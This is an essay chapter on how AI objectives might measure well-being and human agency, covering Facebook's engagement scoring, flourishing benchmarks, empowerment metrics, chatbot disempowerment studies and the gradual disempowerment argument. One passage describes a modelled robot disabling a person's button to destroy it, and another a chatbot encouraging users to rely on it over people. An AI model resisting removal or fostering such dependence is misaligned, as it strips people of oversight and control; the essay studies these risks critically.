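Once the council has separate questions, it still has to decide how much weight to give each answer. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot proposed that people's own choices should determine these weights. They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options that differed slightly in several aspects. One option might bring a little more financial security, and the other a slightly stronger sense that one's life has value.

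They assumed that a small change in a person's situation changes utility by roughly

ΔU ≈ m₁Δa₁ + m₂Δa₂ + ... + mₙΔaₙ

where Δa is the change in each aspect and m is its marginal utility, the value of a little more of it. They estimated these weights from the choices, much as developers estimate a reward function, so nobody had to say what meaning was worth as a number.

Happiness and life satisfaction, which surveys usually ask about, received high weights. So did aspects of life that standard surveys rarely cover, including the well-being of one's family, being a good person who lives by one's own values, and having options and the freedom to choose among them. When respondents were asked which national policy they would vote for, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power ranked near the top. This evidence suggests that an index of happiness and life satisfaction omits much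 that people would give something up for.

The choices were imaginary, though, so respondents could say they would rather be moral than rich without giving anything up. Many of the aspects also overlap. A family's happiness is part of its well-being, so an index that adds both counts some of that well-being twice. Any value that the four economists did not think to list could not receive a weight.

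Having a system maximize the index raises another difficulty, because the weights hold only for small changes from where people are now. In the earlier example of the council's budget, an extra pound did equal good everywhere at the best division. A survey taken at that point would correctly find that residents valued an extra pound's worth of health, comfort or meaning equally. An index with those equal weights would give the same total to every division of the budget, including one that spent nothing on meaning. Even though the survey had measured residents' preferences perfectly, the index would not register the loss. Repeating the survey would reveal the mistake, provided the council did so before it had moved much of the money.

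### Facebook's score for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change the goal of its news feed teams from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that connecting with people one cares about is good for well-being, while passively reading or watching may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. The company also had a commercial motive. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, its staff worried that users were commenting and posting less.

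Facebook had no direct measure of whether an exchange was meaningful, so it used points. In the version the *Journal* described, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment, a message or a reply accepting an invitation earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how closely the people were connected, and ranked posts higher if it predicted they would score well.

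The points probably reflected something real, since people tend to write at greater length to those they care about. But they also write at length to people who have made them furious. Before the adjustment for closeness, a holiday photograph with 300 likes would earn 300 points, and a post that set off 20 long, angry comments would earn 600.

Facebook's data scientists reported internally that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent material were especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had begun attacking their opponents more because those posts now reached more people. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative. Staff proposed several fixes, and in 2020 the company stopped boosting civic and health posts that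 it predicted people would reshare widely. According to the documents, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this to other subjects if it would significantly reduce engagement.

The documents, which former employee Frances Haugen leaked, do not compare the whole site with and without the change. Parties also have an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for their own campaigns. Facebook replied that the divisions in society long predated the ranking change and that any system would promote some objectionable posts. The best evidence concerns one component of the ranking, the angry reaction. Facebook reduced its value to zero in 2020, and the *Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content while remaining as active as before.

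Much of the fault was bad measurement. Facebook counted activity that often accompanied meaning, then rewarded people for that activity. Changing the value of an emoji corrected one weight, but no set of weights could distinguish a long comment to a grieving friend from one to an enemy. People may also click on things they would not endorse on reflection, which is a problem for any method that infers values from behaviour.

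### When the number replaces the value

Facebook's users could still complain that their arguments were not meaningful. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more complete failure, which he calls value capture. A person whose values are rich, subtle and partly unformed enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over her thinking about what to do. For example, someone buys a step counter for her health and ends up caring about steps, or a scholar who wanted to understand something starts choosing projects for the citations.

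Value capture differs from the usual case of Goodhart's law, in which people still care about what the metric stood for and so can see that the metric has failed. After value capture, they judge their own success by the metric. Nguyen objects that they have handed over part of the work of deciding what matters to them. An institution's number has to mean the same thing to thousands of strangers, so it cannot be adjusted to the details of one person's life. He draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants once had to ask themselves what kind of legal education they wanted, but after a magazine began ranking the schools, many aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

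If the town gave residents a weekly purpose score based on hours of volunteering, the baker might sign up for shifts at the food bank and see her score rise. After a few years she might sincerely tell the council that her life had never had more purpose. She might be right, but if she had come to mean by "purpose" whatever the score counted, the council could no longer use her answer as an independent check on the score.

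A defender of metrics can reply that people's own sense of what matters is often vague, self-serving or inherited. A school that says it builds character may be concealing that its poorer pupils can't read, and a reading test lets parents who have no influence with the head teacher show that they can't. Numbers can also help people do what they already want. A new runner may follow a training plan strictly for three months, knowing that it is only a plan, and stop using it after the race.

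Nguyen accepts much of this. In *Games* (2020), he argues that people can enjoy taking on a narrow goal for a while because they can drop it when the game ends. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can still step back from a metric and revise it, which is easier with a training plan than with a ranking that decides who gets a job. His evidence consists mainly of well-chosen cases, and it does not show how often people lose the ability to step back or how many recover it once the metric is removed.

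### Scoring AI systems on flourishing

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to judge AI systems by whether they help people live well. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, make the general case for this in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They compare today's alignment research, which concentrates on preventing harm, to psychology when it mainly studied illness. Measures that diagnose depression don't define a good life, and a chatbot that avoids every known harm may still not help anyone live one.

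Proponents of positive alignment define it as building systems that remain safe while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing, in ways that vary with context and that users decide for themselves. They recognize that a system could be paternalistic and push everyone toward its designers' idea of a good life, so they want people to choose whether a system should follow their instructions or hold them to their long-term goals. This is a sensible safeguard as long as users' goals are their own. Value capture would weaken it, because users who took their idea of flourishing from the system's scores would freely authorize the system to keep guiding them by those scores.

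*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to quantify flourishing. Its Flourishing AI Benchmark asks a language model 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some have correct answers. The rest ask for advice, which other language models mark against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the user can act on it. Each subject's score is the geometric mean of three parts: the factual answers, the advice on that subject, and any bearing that advice on other subjects has on it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven subject scores. Because a geometric mean multiplies scores instead of adding them, a high score on one subject cannot easily make up for a very low score on another.

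This protects the dimensions on the list from neglect, but the meaning score is odd. Its factual part is a set of multiple-choice philosophy questions from a standard test of language models. For the advice part, a language model rewrote the same questions as requests for help with someone's life. The 28 models averaged 49 on the factual part, 58 on the advice and 62 on advice about other subjects, which gives a meaning score of 56. If a model with those scores learned enough philosophy to get 98 on the multiple-choice questions, its meaning score would rise to about 71, even if its advice got no better.

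The choice of dimensions also affects the overall score. Six come from VanderWeele's work at Harvard. The seventh, faith, draws partly on research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, and on the views of Gloo, the technology company that directed the project. VanderWeele treats religious community as a route to flourishing, not one of its main components. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72 out of 100, but scored only 43 on faith. Without that dimension, its overall score would have been 78.

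In a later version of the benchmark, the scores depended on whose idea of flourishing the judges applied. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, put a revised set of 807 questions to 20 models and had the answers marked twice, once by general criteria and once by Christian ones. The average score fell from 78 by the general criteria to 61 by the Christian ones, and the meaning score fell from 74 to 55. One question came from a person with a successful career who felt that nothing mattered any more. A typical answer, which suggested mentoring others and reflecting on one's values, did well by the general criteria. It did badly by the Christian ones, under which purpose is a calling that people receive rather than work out for themselves.

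Skytland and colleagues conclude that current models have an unacknowledged secular outlook. Buddhist or Marxist criteria would presumably produce a drop too, so the 17-point drop mostly measures the distance between two standards. It does show that the general score is not neutral between accounts of the good life, so a designer who trained a model to raise that score would be choosing one of those accounts.

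*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) measures models' behaviour over whole conversations. It combines 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing something a model should do or avoid. Ten recent models held 48,540 six-turn conversations with language models playing teenage and adult users, and another model judged the transcripts. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of cases and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. The figures were lower, at 56.0% and 43.9%, in the category that includes purpose and agency.

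The longer format reveals behavior that a single answer would not show. In one conversation, a simulated user complained that her sister had given her unwanted advice about her troubles at work. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation." A user might rate that answer highly right after receiving it, even if it made her less likely to call her sister.

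Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also checked their measurements more thoroughly than the earlier projects did. Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics. On the four metrics that several experts rated, the automated judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. Pairs of experts agreed less often, between 44% and 73% of the time depending on the metric. The experts considered the example conversations an adequate test in only 20 of 33 assessments. The ranking of models also depends on how the results are weighted. GPT-5.6 Luna came second at avoiding harm when every conversation counted equally, but fourth when every benchmark counted equally.

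This kind of checking can show that the judge applies a criterion roughly as people would, but not that users of a high-scoring model go on to lead better lives. Hilliard and colleagues say that testing this would require following people over time, and in 2025 they had not yet compared their automated judges with human ones. Skytland and colleagues say they do not measure effects on behaviour or spiritual life, and ImpactBench does not involve real users.

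Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people for a trial. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. This result is a reason for caution about benchmarks of good advice, which tend not to distinguish advice that people accept from advice that improves their lives. The trial tested a single conversation with an older model, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

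*Position* (2026), a position paper that argues for optimizing language models for well-being, proposes using established questionnaires to ask willing users about their lives days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers for evaluation, which would supply much of the missing evidence. Later, where the answers proved valid, developers would use them for training. That would bring back the problem Facebook had, because a model could learn what leads people to give high ratings.

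Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further and put flourishing into the objective itself:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit, engagement or output, F is a weighted sum of six kinds of well-being, and α and β set the balance between Π and F. They expect β to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant. Meaning comes under spiritual well-being, whose indicators include people's ratings of their own sense of purpose and their participation in religious practices and community service. Because surveys are slow and expensive, they want to supplement surveys with records that institutions can track in real time. However, a system could raise attendance at community events without making anyone's life more meaningful.

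Ruan and colleagues also define a return on flourishing, the change in F divided by the resources spent. A system that maximized this ratio would favour cheap, trivial improvements. It would choose a one-pound reminder that raised F by 0.01 over a thousand-pound course of therapy that raised it by 5. They propose limits on how far gains in one dimension can offset losses in another, and they do not claim that the formula is ready for use as a reward function. They have not calibrated the weights, and nobody has yet tested the framework in a field trial.

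## Human agency as something an objective can lose or protect

A widower in the town asks the system for a warm flat near his daughter, dinner at six and no more paperwork. Within a month he has all three. He never asked for a kitchen, so the flat doesn't have one, and he can't cook or have friends round to eat. The system chose the street and the furniture, and it now answers his letters. To get a good price, it signed a ten-year lease and sold his house. If the council asked, he would say he got everything he wanted.

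He has nevertheless lost agency in three senses. He has fewer options, someone else makes his decisions, and he can't easily change course. People can have some of these kinds of agency without the others. An heir whose trustee runs the family firm may have many options but decide nothing. A nun who takes lifelong vows decides for herself to give up the ability to change course. An objective could protect a person's options without protecting the other two kinds of agency, and most of the mathematics on agency is about options.

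### Counting options in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, which they called empowerment. For a person in state s it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the person's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces an observer's uncertainty about S′. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The maximum is over all the ways the person could assign probabilities to the actions.

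Suppose a woman stands in a hall with eight doors, each of which always opens onto a different room. If she picks a door at random, an observer who did not see her pick has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about which room she will enter. Seeing her pick would remove all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If the system locks six of the doors, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and with one door left it is zero. Empowerment is also lower when options are unreliable. If each of the two remaining doors leads to the other's room one time in ten, she has only about 0.53 bits.

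Taking the maximum stops duplicate actions from distorting the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same outcome and one to a different outcome. If the agent chose evenly among all 100, its choice would carry only about 0.08 bits of information about what happens next. If it instead chose the one distinct action half the time, its choice would carry the maximum of one bit, which is the correct value for a choice between two outcomes.

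The woman in the hall still has 3 bits of empowerment if she goes to the kitchen every day. She also has them if the system picks a room for her each morning, provided she could refuse, so empowerment does not measure whether she makes her own decisions. It captures her ability to change course only if someone keeps measuring it. If every door locked permanently behind whoever walked through it, she would have 3 bits in the hall and none once she entered a room.

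### Helping people without knowing their goals

An assistant that tries to work out what someone wants may guess wrong. An empowerment objective may avoid this problem by rewarding the assistant for increasing what the person is able to do. For example, a person behind a locked door is usually better off with the door open, whatever she wants to do next. A penalty for closing off options would not give the assistant a reason to open it.

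Christoph Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should keep people's empowerment high, as part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The main obstacle was computing empowerment, which is very hard in any realistic setting. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for a simpler quantity, the variety of final states a person would reach by acting at random. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to estimate how strongly a person's actions influence what happens later, and their method, like Du's, does not infer the person's goal.

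Neither has any place for goals at all, and Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, think this is a mistake, because power is the ability to get things one might want. Their robot does not try to learn a person's actual goal. It considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates, for each goal g, the probability V(g) that the person would reach it if she tried. Her power is

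W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

The exponent can take other values, but the experiment uses 2. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so eight such goals still give 3 bits. Squaring the probability of success favours reliable options. Two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time are worth log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Estimating V(g) requires a model of how people behave, including their habits and mistakes, so the robot has reasons to be clear about what it will do and not to overwhelm people. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham calculate that it would offer about e^β − 1 options to someone who picks imperfectly, where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. That is roughly six options when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many as it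 could.

The robot also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and delay does little harm, the robot does best to act only after she has confirmed her order once. By their formula, confirmation raises her chance of getting what she meant from 0.89 to 0.96, with both figures slightly discounted for delay.

Heitzig and Potham's other addition is a penalty of 2^(−W) for each person in a group, where W is that person's power in bits. Their objective sums these penalties, which are largest for people with little power. If two people have 1 bit each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one person's last choice raises her penalty to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however powerful the other becomes. Heitzig and Potham chose this sum to protect a minimum of individual choice.

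The protection is weaker in larger groups. With three people at 1 bit each, the penalty starts at 1.5, and the robot could lower it to nearly 1 by taking away one person's last choice and making the other two enormously powerful. The 2026 version of the objective has a parameter ξ that protects one person's last bit against any gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit. A town of 10,000 people would need a ξ of more than 13, and at that level the objective would depend almost entirely on the least powerful residents.

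Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. In all five training runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where she wanted to go. The test shows the objective can produce helpful behaviour with one person and one obstacle. Heitzig and Potham say that tests in large settings with real people are still needed.

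### How a system could raise the score and leave people worse off

Many options are worthless to the person who has them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can help a person in one of two ways over three steps. It can give her a board of seven switches that do nothing she cares about, or it can let her reach whichever of four goals she has. If she gets the switches, she can flip one or none at each step, which makes eight possibilities, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits in total. If she gets help with her goals, she can reach one of the four at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment gives her the switches because they provide more bits, and she reaches none of her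 goals.

The two kinds of measure also differ outside this contrived example. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so none of the difference came from useless switches.

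Counting goals instead of states solves the switchboard problem only if the list of goals is sensible. If the list treats every arrangement of the switches as a separate goal, the switchboard again counts as valuable. If it omits cooking for friends, the widower's kitchen counts for nothing. Whoever writes the list can leave things out, as the council did with its four scores, although it is easier to make a broad list of what people might want than of what they do want.

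A longer horizon also makes the useless switches look better, because they add 3 bits at every step. After 30 steps the board is worth 90 bits and the real help about 6.9. But a short horizon misses slow losses. Over a week, the widower can do nearly everything he could do before he moved, and the loss appears only over the years in which he might have wanted to leave. Heitzig and Potham discount distant goals rather than exclude them, using a factor of 0.99 per step in their experiment. That is harmless in a small grid, but if a step were a day, a goal a year away would keep under 3% of its value even before squaring, and learning a trade or raising a child would hardly count.

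People can also have power without noticing it. Some versions of empowerment measure an agent's influence over what it later perceives, rather than over the later state of the world. Influence then counts only if the agent can observe it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes. A resident whose letter changes the parks budget gains no empowerment on this measure unless she finds out, but a button that lights up when she presses it and does nothing else gives her one bit. For the same reason, an interactive version of Nozick's experience machine could score very highly.

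Empowerment has a different problem when she doesn't know an option exists. If tenants can appeal against a housing decision but nobody tells them, empowerment still counts the appeal in full, because the maximum covers everything a person could do. It also counts a lift whose buttons someone has rewired to the wrong floors. Heitzig and Potham's measure does better in both cases because it depends on whether she would reach the floor she wanted. But the robot estimates this from its model of her, and they warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking.

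Helping one person can take power from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that her staff have nowhere to meet. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes around a grid, and trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than with a comparison assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the upper figure as 56% for what appears to be the same work. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the assistant's objective made a large difference.

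An objective that counts everyone would at least include the staff's loss. But Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they have not studied people's ability to influence one another's power. A landlord's options include evicting his tenants, for example, and the tenants' options depend on whether he does.

The last problem is that the system may prevent people from removing it. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person has buttons to pause or destroy a robot, and the robot can disable either one. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if its help makes too large a difference to the person. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the robot disables a button only when doing so increases human power by their measure. But a town that cannot remove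 its system can no longer reverse the decision that affects all its others, and this becomes more likely the more useful the system is.

### Testing chatbots for support of agency

Nobody can compute a chatbot user's empowerment in bits, so researchers have studied how models behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future through action. They chose six behaviours that they think support it and tested 25 language models on 500 simulated requests per behaviour.

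| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph containing one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions to the user | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
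| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the model | 33.0% |

Sturgeon and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 3,000 candidate requests for each behaviour and grade their quality. They kept the best 2,000 and selected 500 varied ones from those. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the answers by deducting points from ten. In one request, a statistics student asked for help working out why a measure of fit was falling, without being told the answer. A model that asked guiding questions and suggested a small experiment got full marks, while one that explained the answer scored zero.

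To check o3's marking, 468 people rated 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with their average was 0.58, while a typical individual's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. The low agreement among people suggests that they do not share a clear idea of what supporting agency means, which limits what a developer can learn from any score.

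Results also varied across the six behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, where they averaged 25.1%. They were also the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, at 59.5%, compared with 17.8% for xAI's models. xAI's models tended to do well where following instructions was enough. Newer models were not reliably better. Several of the latest asked clarifying questions much more often than their predecessors, but Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% with Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% with Claude 4.

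All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. ImpactBench covers models from 2026, but its tests are too different for the results to show a trend. Sturgeon and colleagues ask developers not to optimize for their scores. A model could raise its score for clarifying questions by pressing an experienced user for details that the user left out on purpose, wanting the model's best guess.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

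*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

This definition is closest to the second sense of agency, making one's own decisions, but it also requires that the decisions rest on accurate beliefs. It depends very little on how many options a person has. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is empowered in this sense, although he has hardly any options. Someone with many options is not empowered if a chatbot has falsely convinced her that her sister is plotting against her.

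Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an automated tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They mostly measured potential rather than actual distortion because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or did next. They also used Clio to look for conditions that raise the risk, such as the user being in a vulnerable state.

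Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. A service with ten million conversations a day could have thousands of such cases daily. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Some users asked for every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending it. Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. A few sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

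In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. A chatbot trained on such ratings could therefore learn to take over more of people's decisions.

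The comparison is limited because users who leave feedback may be unusual, and they rate an answer before living with its consequences. Someone discussing a break-up may also approve more readily than someone fixing a spreadsheet, whatever the chatbot says. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people leaving feedback had changed.

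### The case for delegation

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may also reflect a robust desire to defer. Such a desire is not irrational. The widower hated paperwork for forty years. If he no longer has to fill in forms, he can spend the morning with his grandchildren, and a friend who insisted that he do the forms himself for the sake of his agency would be a nuisance. Attention is limited, so someone who had to make every decision herself would have little left for the ones she cared about.

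Delegating is itself a decision, as when patients let surgeons choose the technique or savers let fund managers choose the shares. Sharma and colleagues accept that neither deference nor the loss of a skill is necessarily disempowering, citing people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. On their account, losing a skill matters when people needed it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. HumanAgencyBench applies a stricter standard. If a user asks a model to choose between two job offers because she is too stressed to think, the model loses points for simply choosing, even though she may know exactly what she is doing.

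Delegation seems safest when the person knows what she has handed over and can take it back. The widower's paperwork passes this test, since he could ask for his letters back tomorrow, but the ten-year lease does not. A system could follow a rule of taking over whatever people ask it to while making sure they can reverse the arrangement.

Such a rule would still have two weaknesses. People's wishes can adapt to the arrangement until nobody wants to take anything back. People can also keep the right to take things back but lose the ability to do so. If the parks committee hands over its budget for a year, the members can resume the work afterwards. After fifteen years, the people who knew which contractor to trust and why the east field floods will have moved away or died. Each resident may have been right to prefer a free evening to another meeting, but together they have lost the ability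 to run their parks.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future if institutions stop needing them, even if no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. O'Neill and colleagues would disagree. They argue that an economy built around growth already fails people and the environment, and point out that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. If they are right, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but also less reason to trust such an economy with powerful AI.

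Kulveit and colleagues think two things keep these systems aligned with human interests. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century.

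When AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the argument continues, firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Young people see less point in training for jobs that may vanish. A strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves nothing, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Both means of keeping institutions in line would therefore weaken.

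Two further premises imply that the drift would be faster and harder to stop. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems would also spread between institutions, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money influencing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens. In the milder version, people stay comfortable while the economy increasingly serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the more extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, and may die out.

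The strongest reply is that people can have influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they own a great deal of property and politicians court their votes. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, citizens could be like shareholders with unusually good managers. They could ask those systems to warn them when an institution was drifting and to help them correct it, much as Carl Shulman argued in reply to Christiano. On this view, gradual disempowerment requires either AI that does not really serve people or people failing, for an implausibly long time, to use AI that does.

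Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this, arguing that making each system obey its user is not enough because anyone who slows down to keep control loses out to competitors. The comparison with pensioners is also less reassuring than it looks, since pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day. Countries that live largely on oil are a closer parallel, and the evidence from them is mixed. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

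The reply is more convincing against the claim that the loss would be permanent than against the claim that incentives would shift. It also works best for people who own assets. A citizen with shares in the companies that run the machines has a claim on what they produce, while a citizen with only her labour to sell would depend on her vote and on the government still having reasons to count it.

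## Reproduction and people who do not yet exist

Unlike a citizen whose labour nobody needs, the children who might have lived in the town's larger flats cannot vote or answer a survey. An objective can omit the wishes of residents who might want children, the interests of the children they might have, or both, and correcting one omission does not correct the other. For example, if the council asked every resident, found that none of them wanted a child and built accordingly, it would fully satisfy their wishes, but without newcomers the town would be empty within a century.

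Daily choices reveal little about whether people want children. Residents choose meals hundreds of times a year, so a system soon learns what they like. They decide about having a child a few times in their lives, often with a partner who wants something different, and some decide by putting it off until it is too late. In the town's records, a couple in a one-bedroom flat look the same whether they don't want children or want them but have given up looking for a flat with a second bedroom.

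A better survey would help that couple, but not the children they might have. The council can't easily speak for those children either, because its decisions help determine who they will be. If the larger flats arrive two years late, couples will conceive at different times and have different children. A child who grows up in the late flats can't complain that the delay harmed her, since without it her parents would have had someone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A council can therefore leave the next generation with worse lives than it might have had, without making any particular person worse off.

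### Universe 25

The best-known story of a population that stopped reproducing despite having everything it needed comes from an experiment on mice. In July 1968, John B. Calhoun, who studied animal behaviour at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a square metal pen he called Universe 25. *Death Squared* (Calhoun, 1973) describes the pen as 2.57 metres across, with 256 nest boxes that could hold 3,840 mice. The mice could not leave, but they always had food and water, a comfortable temperature and no predators.

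At first the population doubled about every 55 days, and it reached 620 by day 315. It then grew much more slowly and peaked at about 2,200 on day 560. No pup born after day 600 survived, and the last conception came at about day 920. By June 1972, nearly four years after the start, 122 mice were left, all well past breeding age. Extinction was therefore a safe forecast, but Calhoun had not yet observed it when he wrote his paper. He projected that the last male would die in May 1973.

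During the slowdown, mothers abandoned or attacked their young, and many males stopped defending territory. Some of the males born later, whom Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", never fought or courted and only ate, drank, slept and groomed themselves. Calhoun blamed a shortage of social roles. In the wild, young mice that find no place in a group move away, but in the pen they stayed and were attacked or withdrew. Pups raised amid this disorder never learned to court or care for young.

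Some writers now use the experiment as a warning about AI. *Is Silicon Valley Building Universe 25?*, an essay in the newsletter The Honest Broker, considers what people would do if AI met all their needs. It cites Calhoun's mice to argue that if mice need challenges to flourish, people need them even more. The essay treats people's declining interest in marriage and children as a sign that the same process has begun.

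This reading assumes that abundance caused the collapse, but the mice also lived in a crowd they could not leave. At the peak there were more than 300 mice per square metre of floor, although they could also use the walls. Calhoun would have needed a second pen with the same food and more room, or with an exit, to separate these causes. An earlier experiment of his came closer. *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2008), a history of his work, describes a quarter-acre outdoor pen that he stocked with rats in 1947. He calculated that it could hold 5,000. The population levelled off at 150 and never passed 200 in two years, but it did not die out.

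Other researchers have not reproduced the collapse either. *Mouse Utopia*, a critical web essay, found only two partial replications. In 1966 Kessler, a doctoral student, started with 16 pairs of mice from four strains. They reached extreme densities and infant mortality was high, but the population remained stable. Mice he moved to roomier quarters began to breed normally. In 1971 Hammock's main population settled at a low density, and when he removed some mice, the rest bred enough to replace them.

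The essay also suggests two explanations that Calhoun did not test and that remain unproven. His eight founders probably came from a single inbred strain, so harmful genes could have accumulated. Infection could also have spread, since his team cleaned the pen about every six weeks but never sterilized it. When Calhoun moved survivors from his crowded pens elsewhere, they still bred poorly. He took this as evidence of lasting social damage, but sterility from disease or harmful genes would explain it equally well.

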